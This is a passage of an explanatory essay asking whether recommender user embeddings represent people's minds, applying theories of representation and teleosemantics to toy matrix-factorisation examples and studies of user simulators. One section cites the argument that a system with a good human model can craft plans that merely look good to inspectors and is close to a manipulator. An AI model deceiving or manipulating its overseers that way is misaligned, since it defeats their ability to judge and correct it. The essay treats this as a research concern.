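# When does a learned user embedding represent a person's mind? Theories of mental representation applied to recommender and policy networks

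## What a user embedding is, and what it could mean for it to represent someone

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, products or posts to show each person. Many such systems hold a list of numbers for each user, which engineers call a user embedding or user vector. The system scores each item in its catalogue by comparing this list with a similar list for the item. Engineers tend to speak of the user vector as a description of the person's tastes. For example, *Embedding in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) says that embeddings "capture the underlying preferences and intrinsic characteristics" of users and items.

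A preference is a state of mind. People can have one and never act on it, or act against it for years. When engineers say that an embedding represents a user's preferences, they are therefore relating numbers in a computer to somebody's mind, without specifying the relation. The same issue arises for policy networks, which are trained networks that choose actions. A language model choosing its next words is one, and its internal vectors can vary with the person it is talking to. Philosophers have developed several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, mostly with brains and animals in mind. Few of them have looked at user embeddings, so reaching a verdict usually means checking a theory's stated conditions against how these systems work.

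### Learning a vector for each user

The classic way to learn user vectors is matrix factorisation. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009) describes the method, drawing on Koren, Bell and Volinsky's winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The data form a table of star ratings with a row for every user and a column for every film. Most cells are empty because each person has rated only a small share of the films. The method gives each user a vector p and each film a vector q of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. It predicts a rating by taking the dot product of p and q, which means multiplying each number in p by the matching number in q and adding the results. Koren and colleagues interpret each number in p as how interested the user is in films that score high on the matching number in q.

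Training fills in the numbers. The system loops through the known ratings, and for each one it computes the error e, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. Then it adjusts both vectors:

p ← p + γ(e·q − λp)

q ← q + γ(e·p − λq)

The learning rate γ sets the size of each step. The constant λ penalises large numbers so that the model does not simply memorise the ratings in the table. Over many passes, these steps reduce the total squared error.

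Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with the match between a person and a film, and Koren and colleagues account for it separately. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and a user named Joe gives 0.3 less than other people do. This gives an estimate of 3.9 stars for Joe and *Titanic*, and the vectors only have to account for the difference between that estimate and his actual rating. *A Survey of Latent Factor Models in Recommender Systems* (2024) still gives the same dot-product rule.

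Where a platform has clicks and no stars, the system can predict the probability of a click. A standard way to turn a score s into a probability is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which sends a score of 0 to 0.5, large positive scores towards 1 and large negative ones towards 0. A toy system with two numbers per vector shows how it works:

| | Horror film (1, 0) | Romance (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
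| User A (1.2, −0.4) | score 1.2, click probability 0.77 | score −0.4, click probability 0.40 |
| User B (1.2, 0.4) | score 1.2, click probability 0.77 | score 0.4, click probability 0.60 |

A and B get the same treatment for horror and different treatment for romance, and the sign of one number makes the whole difference.

Suppose A now clicks on the romance. The predicted probability was 0.40, so the error is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. With a learning rate of 0.5, no penalty and the film vectors held fixed, A's vector changes by 0.5 × 0.60 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.30). Its second number rises from −0.40 to −0.10, which raises the predicted probability of a click on the romance to 0.47. Its first number does not change because the first number in the romance's vector is zero.

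That update used only behaviour, in the form of A's old vector, the film's vector and the fact of a click. The calculation would be the same whether A had developed a taste for romance, a partner had been using the remote, or the poster had made the film look like a thriller.

Recommender researchers know that behaviour is imperfect evidence of preference. Koren and colleagues note that heavy advertising can sway ratings, that members of a household may take turns on one account, and that a single event can have causes unrelated to preference. They propose giving more weight to behaviour that recurs. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, add that the meaning of a click depends on the setting. A click may suggest that a web search result was useful, but a news reader can get everything they need from a headline without clicking. Star ratings are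 closer to testimony than clicks are, but rating is still a behaviour, and Ekstrand and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the rater is judging the item in general or only for the occasion. Some systems also use demographic facts such as age group or postcode, which are not states of mind either.

The toy example labels its axes "horror" and "romance" for convenience. In a real system the engineer chooses only the number of factors, as the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains, and the factors need not match any trait that people would recognise in a user or a film. Some factors can still be interpreted. Koren and colleagues could read the first factor in the Netflix data without much trouble, with lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads at the other. Zhao and colleagues' term "unexplainable" may therefore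 be too strong.

Even a readable axis has no fixed direction, though. If we flip the sign of the second number in every user and film vector, A becomes (1.2, 0.4), the romance becomes (0, −1), and their dot product is still −0.4. Every other score and the size of the penalty also stay the same, so the training objective doesn't favour either version. But A now has the vector that B had before the flip, so a user's vector alone doesn't determine what that user likes. It does so, if at all, only together with the film vectors and the rule that combines the two.

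### Building the vector from recent history

Learning a separate vector for each user works badly for people who have rated almost nothing. Koren and colleagues already had a partial remedy. Their method gives every item a second vector, adds up the second vectors of all the items for which the user has shown a preference by watching or buying, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of items. If the second vector is (1, 0) for every horror film and (0, 1) for every romance, someone who has watched three horror films and one romance gets (3, 1)/√4 = (1.5, 0.5). Watching one more romance changes this to (3, 2)/√5 ≈ (1.34, 0.89).

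Their full model adds this sum to the learned vector p. Other models omit p. Zhao and colleagues describe NSVD, which represents users purely as combinations of item factors, and NAIS, which uses attention, a learned weighting under which some past items count for more than others. They also describe encoder networks that turn a sequence of interactions into a vector. Koren and colleagues observe that a fan of psychological thrillers may be a fan of crime dramas a year later, so they let p vary with the date. Ekstrand and colleagues describe models that split a user's preferences into a stable part and a short-lived part for current interests.

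When a system computes the user vector entirely from history, a click changes the vector immediately, with no training step for that user. Training adjusts the item vectors and the weights of the network that combines them. In such a system, two accounts with the same history get the same vector, however different their users are, and a couple who share an account get a single vector.

### Vehicle, content, target and consumer

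Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, target and content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses these terms to ask how brain states can be about things outside the brain. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, which in the example would be A's vector, or perhaps just its second number. The target is what the vehicle is about, which could be A's account, A the person, or A's liking for romances. The content is what the representation conveys about its target. Shea ties content to correctness conditions, meaning the way the world has to be for the representation to be right.

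The number −0.4 might represent that A dislikes romances, or that A is unlikely to click on one. A could love romances but be unlikely to click on one because A reads them only in paperback.

The consumer is the part of a system that takes in the vehicle and does something in response. It does not have to understand anything. In one of Shea's examples, the consumers are honeybees that watch an incoming bee's dance and use it to find the nectar. The consumer of A's vector is the layer that multiplies it by a film's vector to get a score.

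A vehicle misrepresents its target when its content is false of that target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. Misrepresentation matters, according to Shea, because it explains failure. For example, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. Similarly, if A's vector has the content that A dislikes romances, but A loves them, that error explains why the system keeps ranking the films A would most enjoy too low.

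Correlation cannot explain how a representation can be false. Shea illustrates purely correlational information with smoke coming out of the windows, which makes it more probable that the house is on fire. If the smoke comes from a stage fog machine, a neighbour who calls the fire brigade is mistaken, but the smoke doesn't misrepresent anything. If smoke is said to represent whatever tends to produce it, its content becomes "fire or fog machine", which is still true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a state's content includes every condition that brings it about, that content becomes a long list of alternatives and can never be false.

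A user vector also correlates with too many things for correlation alone to determine what it represents. The second number in A's vector may vary with A's age, household size, free evenings and what the home page happened to display last month. Picking the strongest correlation does not solve the problem. Shea points out that a neural state usually correlates best with other neural states, its immediate causes and effects, even though an animal's survival may depend on a state that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is nearby. By the same reasoning, a user vector should correlate best with the click log that produced it. If the strongest correlation determined content, every user vector would represent its own click log rather than a person.

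Shea keeps correlation as one ingredient of the theory, but something has to be added to it, and the choice of addition matters in current scientific disputes. Developmental psychologists, for example, disagree about whether infants represent what other people believe or only keep track of what other people do. Shea observes that such disputes are often about more than what the infant responds to and how it behaves. The dispute over user vectors is similar, though here, unusually, engineers can inspect every number involved.

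### Information, usability and use

Some of the confusion comes from the word "representation" itself. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort scientists' uses of the word into three levels: carrying information, being usable, and being used. They do not treat the later levels as more correct, because each level suits a different kind of research. Their definitions are general enough to apply to user vectors, which show how much the three senses differ.

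In the information sense, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. A's vector represents A's clicks because it depends on them. Those clicks presumably depend partly on A's tastes, A's age and the layout of the home page, so the vector represents those too. Baker and colleagues accept that this sense gives no basis for saying that a state misrepresents something. They describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual state depends on the scene as strongly as anyone else's does, so the information sense cannot support the natural description that their visual system has the location wrong.

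In the usability sense, the information must also be relevant to some goal and be in a format that a later process could use. The retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain needs further stages of processing to extract it. Researchers often test for a usable format with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the internal state. If a probe can recover A's age from A's vector, the vector represents A's age in this sense, at least relative to a goal to which age is relevant.

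Error is now possible, but only relative to an assumption about the task. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its response to an outlet is a mistake if its job is to find faces, but correct if its job is to find anything face-like. We can't tell which job it has from data on what it responds to.

A state counts as a representation in the sense of use only if it causally affects what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues cite experiments on monkeys judging which way a field of dots is moving. Interfering with one visual area changes the monkeys' decisions, and researchers who use this sense treat that effect as a crucial part of the case that the area represents motion. The equivalent test is easy to run in an artificial network. Changing A's second number from −0.4 to 0.4, which researchers call an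 intervention, raises the click probability for the romance from 0.40 to 0.60. A's age might fail the same test, since a probe could read it from the vector even if no score depended on it.

Baker and colleagues report that the information sense is "fairly common" in machine learning, where a hidden layer counts as a representation of the input simply because it is a function of the input. People who build recommenders usually ask for somewhat more, since they judge a user vector by how well it predicts ratings or clicks outside the training data. Ekstrand and colleagues include use in their definition of a user model, which is the component that represents the user's preferences "for use in the rest of the system". The claim that "the embedding captures the user's preferences" can fairly be read as saying that it carries information about past choices in a form that helps the system predict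 later ones. That is often true, and engineers can check it, but it could be true even if the vector had no content about the user's mind, because a system can predict clicks well using only regularities in clicking.

Recommender engineers are not the only people who slide between these senses of "represent". At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark with stickers the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some people marked a higher level for their thinking than for their publications, and nobody did the reverse. An informal poll is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the way engineers go from saying that an embedding "carries information about taste" to saying that it "represents taste".

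User vectors easily pass the test of use, because their whole purpose is to produce scores, but passing it does not settle what they are about. Baker and colleagues give the example of a region in the frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the capture of prey. Neuroscientists have known about this region for decades and still disagree about whether its state means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". The second number in A's vector, −0.4, is ambiguous in the same way. It pushes romances down A's list, and we can describe this as the effect of either a dislike attributed to A or a low estimate of how likely A is to click. Intervening on the number gives the same result under both descriptions.

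According to Baker and colleagues, a representation's content can change with its consumer, which may be a whole system, a part inside it or someone outside. A security system could use recordings of a person's brain activity only as a signature, ignoring whatever the activity represented in the brain. User vectors are easy to reuse in this way. An analyst who trains a probe to estimate income from A's vector uses it for a different purpose than the scoring layer does. Even if the vector represents A's income to the analyst, it may not represent A's income, or anything else about A, within the recommender.

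### Why a criterion is needed

What counts as representing a person also matters for AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more work on advanced AI that does not model humans. It warns that a system with a good model of people can produce plans that look good to human inspectors without being good, and that such a system is very close in design to one that manipulates people. Following this advice requires knowing what counts as a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant count even an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. By that standard an accurate click predictor seems to count too, whatever its vectors represent. They frame part of their argument in terms of mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, and concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who design them. On a purely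 informational test, then, almost any useful system models humans a little. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a proposal for an AI that may not model minds in any detail, lists among its requirements "a reliable way to tell" whenever the AI is trying to model a human. A theory of representation could supply a stricter test than mutual information does. Such a test might exclude a film recommender but include a system that works out what its overseers believe, or it might show that the recommender models humans too.

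## Whether a user vector does the work of a representation

A user vector affects what a recommender shows, but that isn't enough to make it a representation of the user. The server's power supply also affects what the recommender shows, and it doesn't represent the user. In *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey asks what more an internal state must do to count as a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. A representation must have content, and the system that contains it must also use it as a representation.

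Someone who calls an internal state a representation may go on to describe a part that only passes on a cause. Ramsey compares this to a biologist who calls a structure in a cell a pump but, when asked how it pumps, describes a sponge, saying that it absorbs a certain chemical and does nothing else.

A state can have content without functioning as a representation, as Ramsey illustrates with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which gives it its content, but it functions as a representation because somebody reads it to find out which way north is. A person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what a compass is for. Nobody reads the states inside a brain or a computer, so a theory has to explain how a mechanism could use a state in a similar way without assuming an inner mind that reads it.

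We can describe any physical system as if it had representations. We could even say that a rock believes it should sit still. Such descriptions are never strictly necessary, since physics could in principle describe everything that happens. Ramsey therefore asks whether describing a system this way helps explain what it does, and admits that answering takes judgement.

### Thermostats and firing pins

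Many alleged representations are what Ramsey calls receptors, internal states that reliably vary with some outside condition and trigger a response. For example, as a room cools, a thermostat's strip of two bonded metals bends and switches on the furnace. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that such states do not meet the challenge, though neuroscientists and builders of neural networks often call them representations.

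The best-developed defence of receptors comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose revised account Facchin summarises in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. A state V indicates a condition T if T is more probable given V than it would be otherwise (P(T|V) > P(T)). The account also requires that V be in the system because it indicates T, whether through design, learning or natural selection.

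The thermostat's strip meets both conditions, but so does the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, it is more likely that someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin because of that connection. Yet the pin does not represent anything, because it only links the trigger to the shot.

User vectors meet Dretske's conditions too. Suppose A and B are the only users of the toy recommender, it shows them the romance equally often, and its predictions are accurate. The overall probability of a click on the romance is 0.50, but it is 0.60 for B, whose second number is positive. Training produced the difference between the two users' numbers because it helps to predict clicks. B's positive number therefore indicates a click in the same sense that the pin's position indicates a pulled trigger. Facchin accepts that Dretske's theory can give receptors content but holds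 that they lack a representational function.

If firing pins represented triggers, almost everything that responds reliably to its surroundings would be a representation. Akagi notes in *Representation Re-construed* that the receptor notion covers edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. On Ramsey's argument, it also covers rusting iron, which would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Facchin adds that we learn nothing new about a thermostat by calling its strip a representation.

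Akagi agrees that these consequences are absurd but doubts that cognitive scientists rely on such a weak notion of representation. Recommender engineers are harder to defend this way, because when they say a vector represents a user, they often mean only that it carries useful information about behaviour.

### Models that a system consults

Ramsey thinks some internal states do pass, namely those that work as parts of a model or simulation. A hiker can use a map to compare routes without walking them, and if the map shows a bridge that has collapsed, that error explains why the hiker gets stuck at a river. A route-planning program can use an internal map in a similar way, without needing an inner reader. Facchin disputes even this case, arguing that some receptors meet Paweł Gładziejewski's strict conditions for map-like representation.

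Ramsey's chapter does not discuss recommenders, so the verdicts on the three designs below come from applying his test and are not his own claims.

### A stored vector that each click nudges

The first design, used by the toy recommender, stores a vector for A and adjusts it after each click using only A's behaviour. This makes the vector look like one more link in a causal chain.

The stored vector persists, which is one important difference from a firing pin. The system can use it to rank tomorrow's films while A is asleep, even if it has deleted A's click log. This might suggest that the vector stands in for A in the meantime.

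However, persistence is not enough to make a user vector a representation. A memory-foam mattress also changes a little with each use, keeps a particular sleeper's impression while they are away, and so responds differently the next night, but we can explain why it is comfortable without saying that it represents the sleeper.

A better argument is that the vector also works for films A has never seen. The mattress only fits a body that has already lain on it, whereas A's vector gives a sensible score to a romance released this morning, once that film has its own vector. The arithmetic alone doesn't explain this success, which also depends on a relation between A's second number and something lasting about A. But a thermostat also works because of a relation between its strip and the room. In A's case, the relation may simply be that people who ignore some romances tend to ignore others. Saying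 that the vector stands in for A would then summarize this regularity without explaining anything further.

The vector might instead hold an instruction, such as "rank romances low". Ward (2026) argues that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. In a plain recommender, A's second number always pushes the same scores in the same direction, so it is hard to separate from that effect. On Ramsey's test, the first design looks more like a receptor with a memory than like a model.

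### A vector recomputed at each request

In the second design, the system keeps A's recent events and computes a new vector from them whenever A opens the app. *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from recommenders of this kind.

This vector is even more like the firing pin. The system computes it from the log, uses it to compute the scores, and can then discard it, so if anything stands in for A between visits, it is the log.

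Still, treating the vector as a representation may help explain the network's recommendations. Suppose one person has watched three slasher films and another has watched three ghost stories. They have no films in common, but the network gives them similar vectors and recommends the same new horror film to both. If we only trace each calculation separately, we miss what the two cases share. We could say that both vectors represent a horror fan, or that both represent a viewing history full of horror. The second description explains the recommendations equally well without assuming anything about either person's mind.

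### A user model run offline

The third design uses a learned model of users to test recommendations before anyone sees them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents an influential early version, meant to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before it is deployed.

Their model takes a person's past slates, meaning the lists of items shown, and past choices. It outputs probabilities for the person's next preferences, u. An assumed rule, the choice model, then gives the probability of each choice from a new slate:

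P(choice | history, slate) = Σ P(choice | u, slate) × P(u | history), summed over the possible values of u

Training adjusts the model until it makes the observed choices likely. To test a new recommender, engineers let it propose a slate, then they draw a choice from the model, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat.

Nobody can observe real preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. The learned model was given only the slates shown to users and the choices users made. The researchers then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning and penalized some of them for shifting preferences away from two baselines. One baseline was the users' initial preferences, and the other was the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The score below adds up engagement under the users' current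 preferences and under each baseline.

| Recommender | True score | Score according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model clearly separates the penalised recommenders from the others, but it reverses the order of the two penalised ones. It also rates the unpenalised recommender that trained on it much too favourably.

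Saying that the model stands in for the users helps explain the recommender's success here. The recommender in the last row never interacted with the simulated users during training, yet it scored 15.52 with them. The training calculations explain how it got its weights, but to explain why those weights worked, we also need the fact that the model responded to slates much as the users would have. The model's errors matter too, because an engineer who trusted the score of 7.17 would overrate a recommender whose true score was 3.36.

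A thermostat also depends on a match with the world, but its strip responds only to the room's actual temperature. The learned model makes predictions about slates that nobody has shown, and training uses those predictions to choose between policies. This is close to comparing routes on a map, so the third design has a much better claim to pass Ramsey's test.

Who or what uses the model's predictions also matters. If engineers only look at graphs of predicted preferences, the model is a representation for people, like a compass. If a training algorithm uses the predictions directly, the model can serve its function without a person reading them.

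A recent successor, *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026), moves from simulated users to a deployed music service whose listeners include older adults with dementia. Some of these listeners cannot easily skip a song or report distress, so the researchers considered it unethical to test unproven recommendations on them. Instead, they trained a model on logs from 939 users to predict how much of a song someone plays, whether they like it, and how pleasant and how energised they report feeling. The new recommender then learned entirely from this model.

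Chan and colleagues report that this training improved predicted mood compared with a copy of the old recommender. The predictions came from the learned model, so they are not direct evidence that listeners felt better. As in the second design, the model contains a vector computed from each listener's history. During a simulated run, the model uses that vector to help predict how the listener would respond to songs they have not heard. The same kind of vector can therefore be a relay in one system and part of a model in another.

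Looking ahead is not sufficient either, as a planner built on ordinary matrix factorisation shows. Trapeznikov and Utushkin (2026), in *Planning over Matrix-Factorization MDPs for Candidate Generation*, calculate how a user vector u would change if the person accepted an item with vector v:

u⁺ = u + Pv(1 − u·v)/(1 + v·Pv)

The matrix P reflects how firmly the existing history determines each part of u. If P is the identity matrix, so that Pv = v, then A's vector changes from (1.2, −0.4) to (1.2, 0.3) when the planner simulates A accepting the romance. A romantic horror film with the vector (0.6, 0.6) then scores 0.90 instead of 0.48, and the planner can take this into account before showing anything.

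However, the planner assumes that the person accepts every item it considers. It simulates how a click would change A's vector but does not predict whether A would click. It therefore models the recommender's own future state more than it models A.

The practical benefit of one-step planning is also uncertain. It found more of people's held-out final interactions than ordinary ranking did on all five datasets, but it used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, while ordinary ranking used the dot product. When both used the dot product, planning did worse on all five. The gain may come more from the change of similarity measure than from planning.

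Newer simulators often include an explicit psychological state. *ShopMind* (2026) simulates how a shopper's "mental state" would change after each possible action, and *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) gives its simulated users hidden states that evolve over time. A variable used to compare possible futures plays the kind of role Ramsey asks for, though calling it a mental state does not make it one.

How well such a model can stand in for people depends on whether it still works when the recommender changes. Xu and colleagues point out that logs don't show how people would have responded to slates they never saw. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) finds that standard simulators can fail under a new policy because their training labels leak information about how an interaction later turned out. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks more directly by comparing its simulated users' verdicts with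 the results of 55 real experiments.

### The argument from object recognition

*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) offers a strong reply to Ramsey's scepticism about neural networks. Poldrack, a neuroscientist, argues that the representations deep networks learn do meet the job description. The main example is networks that recognise objects in photographs.

Even a small greyscale photograph of Poldrack's cat is one of far more possible images than there are atoms in the universe, so no network could store the right answer for each one. A network can recognise a new photograph only if the network's structure matches that of the visible world, where nearby points tend to be related, objects consist of parts, and a cat is still a cat when it moves slightly to the left. Poldrack concludes that the network's internal states not only respond to inputs but also reflect how the world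 is organised, which explains why the network succeeds.

Part of this carries over to recommenders. If a person may or may not have watched each of 1,000 films, there are 2^1000 possible histories, so a recommender cannot memorise an answer for each. It has to rely on structure that people's histories share.

But it is much less clear what that structure is. Poldrack can point to physical regularities that hold wherever someone takes a photograph. Patterns in clicks may come from tastes, but also from advertising, page layout or shared accounts. Trapeznikov and Utushkin note that dot products between user and item vectors are entangled with item popularity. So although a user vector must reflect some structure, it may not reflect the user's mind.

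Poldrack also cites evidence that the networks' layers resemble stages of the monkey visual system. The equivalent for recommenders would be a comparison with preferences measured independently of clicks. But Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between two systems' internal states does not settle what either represents.

Poldrack also argues that a representation can have its usual effects without its usual cause. Researchers can stimulate a mouse's visual cortex and make the mouse behave as if it had seen something. We can likewise change A's second number to 0.4 and raise the romance's score without any click from A. But we can also fire a gun without touching the trigger by pushing the firing pin by hand, so this test does not distinguish representations from receptors. The offline user model meets a more demanding version of the test,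 because the system itself generates the imagined histories and uses them.

Finally, Poldrack argues that a network's training objective determines what counts as an error. A network trained to classify animals makes a mistake if it labels a panda as a gibbon, because its objective was to classify images correctly. Poldrack leaves open whether this approach extends to more abstract mental concepts. Under this approach, a recommender trained on clicks makes an error when it wrongly predicts a click. If A loves romances but never clicks on them, a vector that gives romances a low click probability is not in error.

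## What a user vector was trained to track

Teleosemantics is a more developed philosophical counterpart to Poldrack's appeal to the training objective. In this family of theories, a state's content depends on what the state, or the part of the system that uses it, is supposed to do. For example, the function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Hearts also thump, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that thumping is only a side effect because it didn't help animals survive. A heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective.

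A number's function gives us a standard for calling it wrong, which correlation alone does not. If A's second number, −0.4, is supposed to match how often A clicks on romances, and A clicks on most of them, the number is failing to perform its function.

### From function to content

Philosophers who agree that content depends on function still disagree about how. Their standard example is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies.

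Ruth Millikan derives the content of the frog's brain state from its consumer, the prey-catching system that uses it. In the past, that system's use of the state helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state's content is that there is food there. Millikan treats the honeybee's dance in the same way. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, because flying there after such a dance helped the hive only when the nectar was there.

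Karen Neander argues that a state represents what the system producing it was selected to respond to. Natural selection favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the frog's visual state represents. Selection cannot have favoured frogs for responding to nutrients, because a frog's eye cannot detect them. On this view, a frog that snaps at a drifting speck of soot makes no visual error, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch an experimenter's hand does make one.

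Critics argue that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A fly helped an ancestral frog only if it carried no fatal infection and no crow was waiting nearby, so the theory may imply that the frog's representation means "uninfected food with no crow about". Bergman (2021) distinguishes theories that assign implausible contents from theories with an indeterminacy problem, which fail to assign a unique content at all. The crow objection concerns implausible content, but indeterminacy is the bigger problem for user vectors.

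Shea starts from what a whole system achieves and does not require an identifiable consumer. In one example, a simple robot moves along a line until it reaches a power source at a point T. It gets there from many starting positions, even if someone pushes it off course, and recharging at T keeps it running. One internal register varies with the robot's position. That correlation helps explain how the robot reaches T, so the register represents position. If noise in the register makes the robot stop short, the register has misrepresented the robot's position.

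Reaching T is what Shea calls a task function, an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Second, either somebody must have designed the system to produce it, or the outcome must have been stabilised by evolution, by learning from feedback, or by helping an organism stay alive. A state's content then comes from the correlation that most directly explains how the system performs its task function.

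### Whether training confers functions

User vectors did not evolve, so they have functions of this sort only if something else can play the role of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training plays this role for language models. Training keeps weights that reduce a network's prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They accept that mutations are random while training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. But they don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

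Natural selection also acts on many competing organisms, whereas gradient descent, which reduces error step by step during training, usually adjusts a single set of numbers. Shea's definition allows for this, because feedback can stabilise an outcome without competition. For example, if a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, regardless of evolution's role.

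The toy recommender shows how feedback stabilises a user vector. With no penalty on large numbers, the updates to A's second number cancel out over time only when the predicted click probability equals the share of romances that A clicks on. If A clicks on two romances in every five, the number settles at −0.4 because that value gives a predicted probability of 0.40, which matches A's clicks.

A working recommender seems to meet Shea's conditions. Accurate prediction is the outcome that training stabilises, and a good system achieves it for people with very different histories and for films released after training. The firing pin fails these conditions because, although its movement corresponds to the trigger's and to the shot, the gun reaches no further outcome by different routes in different conditions. Robustness therefore lets teleosemantics exclude the pin, which Dretske's conditions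 did not. But robustness comes in degrees, and a toy system with two users and two films has very little of it.

On Millikan's account, A's particular vector can have a function even though nothing ever selected it from a set of alternatives. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has produced before, yet the pattern is for camouflage against this particular seabed, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the octopus to whatever seabed it is on. Similarly, if the training algorithm has the function of fitting each user's vector to that user's record, A's vector has the function of fitting A's record. The same reasoning applies when a network computes a vector from recent history for someone who joined after training ended.

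### Three selection processes acting on one vector

Companies shape recommenders through experiments as well as gradient descent. They show different versions of a model to different users and keep the one that does better on a measure such as subscription renewals. This is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because companies keep or discard whole models and don't need to know which parameters made the difference. Shea's definition covers lineages of systems as well as individual systems, and it includes cultural transmission, so successive versions of a model could plausibly acquire functions this way.

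Suppose the versions of the model that survived were those that ranked romances low for people like A, because such people tend to cancel when romances fill the home page. On Millikan's theory, the content of −0.4 is what had to be true for the low ranking to help the model survive. That would be something like "romances will not help to keep A subscribed".

A thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why some people find such contents hard to accept. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red. They enjoy the sensation, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise and avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours the mutation only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state means there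 are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks it means red, and observes that a kimu would happily run towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf.

A vector that learns only from clicks resembles the kimu's state. If someone clicks on every romance and then cancels in disgust, the clicks will still have raised the second number. Neander would presumably side with Pietroski in both cases. The vector does not respond to renewals, so the company's experiments cannot have selected it for responding to them.

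Designers' intentions could also supply a function, and Shea distinguishes two ways they might do this. A programmer can decide what an item means, as when a database column represents ages because the programmer set it up to hold them. A's second number gets no content this way, because no programmer decided what it stands for. Engineers can also design a system to bring about some outcome, such as people enjoying the films it recommends. If that is the system's function, −0.4 is right only if A would not much enjoy romances. But Shea's definition also requires the system to produce enjoyment robustly, so the intention alone is not enough.

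| Process | What it favours | What −0.4 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on clicks | Predictions that match clicks | A clicks on about 40% of the romances shown |
| Experiments on renewals, following Millikan | Models whose users renew | Romances will not help to keep A subscribed |
| Designers' intentions | Films that people enjoy | A would not much enjoy romances |

These contents come from applying the theories to a recommender. A single recommender could have all three functions at once, and the functions can conflict. Shea gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres. Pressing the lever has a function based on learning, although it does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction. Similarly, a recommender could become very good at predicting clicks while doing little for anyone's enjoyment. We then have to say which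 function we mean before we can say what the vector represents.

Of the three, only the designers' intentions are about enjoyment itself. Critics can object that an artefact's functions come from the people who make it. Teleosemantics is meant to explain how minds came to have content in the first place, and it cannot do that by appealing to engineers' intentions, which already have content. Shea agrees and sets design aside when explaining where content originally comes from, but he still counts designed outcomes as task functions.

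This objection matters less for user vectors than it might seem, because A's vector could represent A even if its content is partly borrowed from people's intentions. Gradient descent also depends less on those intentions than the objection suggests. Engineers choose clicks as the training target, but they have no opinion about A, and feedback from A's behaviour sets the values in A's vector. Similarly, a sheepdog's eyes have the function of seeing even though breeders decided which dogs would have puppies. The objection does weaken the claim that the system discovered something about A's enjoyment on its own. We have no reason to say it did if enjoyment enters only through what the engineers hoped for.

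### The same number with a different history

A recommender can learn from satisfaction surveys instead of clicks. Suppose a service asks everyone who finishes a romance whether they enjoyed it. A rarely clicks on romances but says yes to 80% of the ones A finishes. B clicks on them often but says yes to only 40%. If we keep the film vectors fixed and train the second number on each kind of data, we get:

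| | Trained on clicks | Trained on survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| User A | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| User B | 0.4 | −0.4 |

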